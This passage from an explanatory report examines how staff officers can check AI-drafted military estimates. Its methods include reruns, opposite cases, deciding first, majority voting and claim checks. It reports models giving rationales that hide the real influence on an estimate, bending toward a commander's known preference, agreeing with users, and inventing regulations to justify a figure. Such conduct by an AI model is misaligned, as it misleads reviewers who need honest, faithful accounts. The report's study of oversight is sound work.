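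Wilcox and Pfaff also found that Donovan lacked geospatial reasoning. If a model used the straight-line distance of 60 km when the road was 80 km long, the march would actually take the reserve five hours and twenty minutes. The division in the rationale would be correct, so the reviewer would find the error only by checking the map.

The two hours of preparation is an inference about the enemy. A coherent rationale can set out the evidence for it, so the reviewer can judge whether four slow moves are enough to support the figure. But the reviewer cannot tell from the rationale how much evidence the draft omits or whether the model used the evidence it cites. Asking for a fuller justification may add errors, since some models in *ARMOR 2025* invented rules when they had to justify an action. A claim that "enemy regulations allow two hours for preparation" would support the estimate only if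 the regulation existed.

The conclusion that the crossing is safe is a claim about overall likelihood, so a reviewer can test whether it follows if the draft gives a likelihood for each premise. Suppose the chance that the reserve needs two hours to prepare is two in three, as its record suggests, and the chance that it drives at 15 km/h instead of 20 is three in four. ICD 203 uses "likely" for probabilities from 55 to 80 percent, so both premises are likely. If either is false, the reserve can arrive by the time the crossing ends. If the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is only one in two, which the directive calls a "roughly even chance". A draft that infers a likely safe crossing from two likely premises can sound right, so the reviewer has to multiply the probabilities to see the mistake.

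The result of the multiplication is only as accurate as the two probabilities, which are inferences about the enemy. The outcome won't show whether the result was accurate either, because a single safe crossing is compatible with a likelihood of 50 percent or 90 percent.

### No direct test with officers

No published experiment appears to have had officers review model-written staff estimates, some with faithful rationales and some with unfaithful ones. The closest studies each lack an essential part of that design. The Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, and the Army Research Laboratory recruited its participants online. The crisis simulations tested models without human reviewers, and Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models among the research still to be done.

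Such an experiment would be difficult but possible. Researchers could take estimates from finished exercises, so that they know when the opposing force arrived. They could then draft each estimate with and without a line about the commander's preference, and count how many right and wrong drafts officers approve.

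## Ways to test an estimate other than reading its rationale

Staff can test a particular estimate without waiting for that experiment. They can rerun the prompt with a change, ask the model to argue the opposite, have the reviewer write down a judgment first, compare several runs, or check the rationale's claims against outside sources. Each check is useful only if wrong estimates fail it more often than right ones.

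### Rerunning the prompt with one change

The officer who drafted the crossing estimate deletes only the line about the commander's preferred site from the prompt and runs it again in a new session. This time the model assumes the reserve needs 30 minutes to prepare. With a four-hour march, the reserve arrives after 4.5 hours, half an hour before the brigade finishes crossing. The deleted line contained no information about the enemy, so an estimate based on the reports should not have changed.

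A single rerun can mislead him, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the line has no effect and the model assumes two hours in half of its runs anyway. The officer would still get two hours with the line and a shorter time without it in one comparison out of four. He therefore runs each version ten times, with these invented results:

| Preparation time | Runs with the line | Runs without it |
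|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 3 |

The line almost certainly matters, because if it had no effect, chance would divide the ten two-hour answers this unevenly only about once in a thousand. The officer also learns that his first rerun was unusual, since the usual answer without the line is one hour. An answer of one hour removes the margin but does not put the enemy at the river half an hour early.

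The deletion might also have changed the answer just by altering the text, regardless of what the deleted line said. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which spacing and capitalisation affected models' output, and in which adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt could make the answers less accurate. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant line deleted instead, would show how much the answers change when the relevant information stays the same. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer, so every version should include the same request for one.

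The officer can also change a fact that should affect the estimate. If he changes the distance to 90 km and the estimate stays at six hours, the model did not calculate it as described in the rationale. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one detail at a time can miss combinations. For example, the reserve's alert status might affect the estimate only if the officer also states in the prompt that its vehicles are fuelled, so changing either detail alone would reveal nothing.

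Their results also suggest which facts to alter. When models predicted people's incomes, badly misleading explanations were about 40 percent more common if the altered case differed in education and about 25 percent more common if it differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. For the crossing, those would include the alert status and the record of past moves. The check is still needed with a more powerful product, since the commercial models in the study showed no clear link between size and faithfulness.

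Rerunning the model with a line removed from its input tests whether the estimate depends on that line, not whether the estimate is accurate. An estimate of two hours may be right even if it changes when the line is removed, and an estimate that stays the same may rest on a misleading report. The officer also has to suspect an influence before he can remove it, and he cannot remove what the model learned in training, such as a tendency to estimate two hours for any armoured reserve.

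### Asking for the opposite case

The reviewer can have the same model write the best case that the reserve will arrive before the brigade has crossed. He should use a new session and not mention which estimate the staff favours, because a model that tends to agree with its users might otherwise write a weak case against that estimate. If possible, a colleague who does not know which text came first should compare the two.

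The reviewer can then ask the model to write a rationale for a different estimate and compare it with the original. For the crossing, the model could write that the reserve has been on alert since yesterday, was ready in less than an hour for two of its last six moves, and will therefore arrive within five hours. If this rationale is as coherent as the original, the original's coherence was weak evidence.

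The case against a well-supported estimate should be harder to write. Suppose engineers have established that the road allows no more than 15 km/h. To argue for an arrival after three hours, the model would have to claim that the reserve can drive at 20 km/h and needs no preparation. A reviewer who knows the road's limit can reject that claim.

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, but they still accepted almost half of them. Palod and colleagues compare the method to asking conference reviewers for reasons to accept a paper and reasons to reject it, so that the person who decides can judge how far to trust their ratings. The machine-generated questions at Fort Polk were also meant to get the staff to look for weaknesses.

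A strong opposite case doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because models can also argue persuasively for false answers. A reviewer who finds both cases equally good should return to the view he held before reading them, not switch to the opposite conclusion. A weak opposite case may only mean that the model wrote badly that time. If both texts omit the same fact, such as the 30 km track, comparing them won't reveal it.

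### Writing down a judgment first

Before opening the draft, the reviewer writes down his own estimate and the reason for it, for example "one hour to prepare, because they are on alert, so five hours in total". The draft's rationale cannot have influenced this estimate. If the draft allows two hours to prepare, he also knows which figure to question.

Suppose that the only question is whether the brigade will finish crossing in time, that the model is right 70 percent of the time, and that a reviewer working on his own would be right 60 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's. He then agrees with 60 percent of the right drafts and 40 percent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so his agreement raises the probability that a draft is right from 70 to 78 percent. His agreement is weaker evidence if he favours the commander's site for the same reason as the model.

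In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures like this one. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual judgments. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, programmed to be right 75 percent of the time, suggested replacements and explained them in terms of flavour and carbohydrate content.

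Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others worked under one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 8 percent of the time if they saw everything at once, 27 percent under a forcing design, and 49 percent with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

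Over all the questions, the forcing designs brought no gain, with 57 percent correct against 56 percent for people who saw everything at once. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people under a forcing design accepted about 67 percent of the right suggestions, compared with 72 percent for the other group. They followed 48 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 64 percent. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance thus rose from about 1.1 to 1.4, a small improvement in discrimination.

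The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first works better than waiting. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research by Green and Chen, in which people made better decisions when they decided on their own before seeing the AI's recommendation. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a headquarters that introduces such a rule should expect complaints and shortcuts.

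Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer difficult questions on their own, then gave them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. Half of the advice was right. The questions came from the reasoning section of the American law school admission test, or asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The others saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or an argument that left them to work out the answer.

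The next table gives the share of people who switched to the AI's answer on the law school questions after first giving a different one. The ratio corresponds to the likelihood ratio for these disagreements.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
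| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Everyone in this experiment decided first, so it does not measure what deciding first achieves, but it does show that deciding first may give little protection. When ordinary advice from the AI was wrong, people who had just given a different answer still switched to the AI's 56 percent of the time. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by more than chance could easily explain, but not when people estimated the contents of the jars. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly.

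Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing may have worsened over-reliance. The main weakness for a staff is that a reviewer who has no idea how long the reserve needs to prepare has nothing useful to write down.

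### Comparing repeated runs

An officer can run the same prompt several times and take the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. It works when the runs that go wrong give different answers from one another and the correct runs agree. In one example, a woman sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. One of five runs adds 48 and 24 and gets 62, but the other four get 72, so the most common answer is correct.

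The example comes from *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, January 2026). Mehta gave four models 100 school mathematics problems and compared single answers with the majority answer from five runs and from twenty.

| Model | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
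| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Only the rise to 90 percent for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. Voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another of Mehta's examples, a babysitter earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is 10 dollars. A single run got this right, but three of the next five gave 12 and outvoted the two that gave 10. With twenty runs, GPT-5.2 solved 18 of the 22 problems it had first missed, but missed 10 of the 78 it had first solved.

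Mehta also tested whether repeated runs make the reasoning more faithful. For each trace, the model gave its answer again without writing out any reasoning, and the trace counted as faithful if the two answers differed. The share of faithful traces barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and rose slightly for DeepSeek. For Claude, it rose from 27 percent with one run to 89 percent with five, then fell to 66 percent with twenty.

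Mehta suggests that Claude was "overthinking" and second-guessing its first ideas when it had to produce several solutions. That is hard to believe, because the model had no access to its other runs. The share of runs in which the reasoning changes the answer should not depend on how many runs a researcher collects. A measurement error seems more likely, and an accuracy of 74.3 percent on 100 problems also suggests that some data are missing. The measure is also weak because it counts a model as unfaithful if it can do an easy sum with or without working. The study gives staff no good reason to expect better rationales from repeated runs.

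Voting strengthens whatever answer a model already tends to give. A majority of five runs will be right 68 percent of the time if the model is right in 60 percent of its runs, but only 32 percent of the time if it is right in 40 percent. In the crossing example, the model assumed two hours in nine of ten runs with the commander's line in the prompt. A majority of five such runs would give two hours 99 percent of the time, and the officer might take that agreement as confirmation. The models in the economics exam also tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

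Using different models removes only the errors peculiar to one of them. If every prompt contains the planning notes, every model receives the commander's preference, and models trained on similar texts may share other biases. An officer gets more independent estimates by changing the input, for instance by giving a second analyst the raw reports without the planning notes. Repeated runs are more useful when they disagree. If half of them give one hour and half give two, the evidence is probably not enough to determine the preparation time, and the draft should not present a single figure as if it were.

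### Checking the rationale claim by claim

The reviewer can treat the rationale as a list of claims to look up. He first works out how wrong each figure would have to be to eliminate the one-hour margin, assuming the others are correct.

| Claim | Margin gone if | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve is 60 km away | 45 km or less | Map and latest sighting |
| It moves at 15 km/h | 20 km/h or more | Engineers' road report, past marches |
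| It needs two hours to prepare | One hour or less | Records of all recent moves, alert status |
| The crossing takes five hours | Six hours or more | The bridging unit's own estimate |

The staff can probably confirm the distance to within a few kilometres, so it is unlikely to be wrong by fifteen. The preparation time is the least certain figure and could easily be wrong by an hour, so the reviewer should start with it.

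A wrong estimate should do worse under this check. If the arithmetic is correct and the enemy still arrives early, one of the figures was wrong or the rationale left something out.

There is some evidence that whether people benefit from an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out. It also mentions research on data analysis in which splitting a task into editable goals and assumptions made the result easier to verify and correct. A staff could require every figure in a draft to carry a report number or the word "assumption". If the reviewer had to search a week of reports for each figure instead, writing a new estimate might be quicker.

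The list contains only what the model put into the rationale, so the reviewer has to add the missing line, "there is no quicker route", before he will look for the 30 km track. The records may also be wrong, or the enemy may behave differently this time. Some claims have no outside source. If nobody has observed the reserve preparing to move, the two-hour figure remains a guess, and the commander needs to know that.

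### Showing or withholding the rationale

People who accept much of this evidence can still disagree about whether reviewers should see rationales at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues want to keep rationales as arguments for people to criticise. They think a good rationale draws attention to assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. They suggest that the model should only present arguments and a person should make the decision. A medical system, for example, would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would choose. Their opinion paper reports no experiment, and they warn that in high-stakes work a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation.

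The case for withholding rationales starts from experiments in which they increased people's reliance on the model. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. In the Army Research Laboratory's experiment, neutral explanations made people follow the model more often without making them measurably more accurate. On this view, a hurried officer would be more careful with a bare figure than with one that came with a rationale. He will read the rationale, find it sensible and approve the estimate, rather than criticise the argument as Herrewijnen and colleagues hope.

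The best argument for keeping rationales is that a bare figure gives the reviewer nothing to check. He cannot look up the two hours if he doesn't know that the model assumed them. In the exam experiment, readers who saw only the answer were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* also describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers when an AI gave them a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and less still when it gave a complete solution.

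People who want to withhold rationales can reply that this argument supports showing the assumptions and sources, which a short table can do without persuasive prose.

Bo and colleagues gave people the argument without the answer, which is close to the proposal to show arguments and leave the decision to a person. On the law school questions, fewer people followed wrong advice, but fewer may also have followed right advice, and the improvement in the ratio between the two could be due to chance. On the jars, people were no better at telling good advice from bad. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the ordinary version.

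A headquarters could combine the two policies by withholding the draft until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and then showing him the draft's claims with their sources. In the crossing estimate, the reviewer risks little by seeing how the model calculated the march time, because he can redo the division. For the preparation time, he would be better off with the records of all six moves than with a sentence that interprets them.
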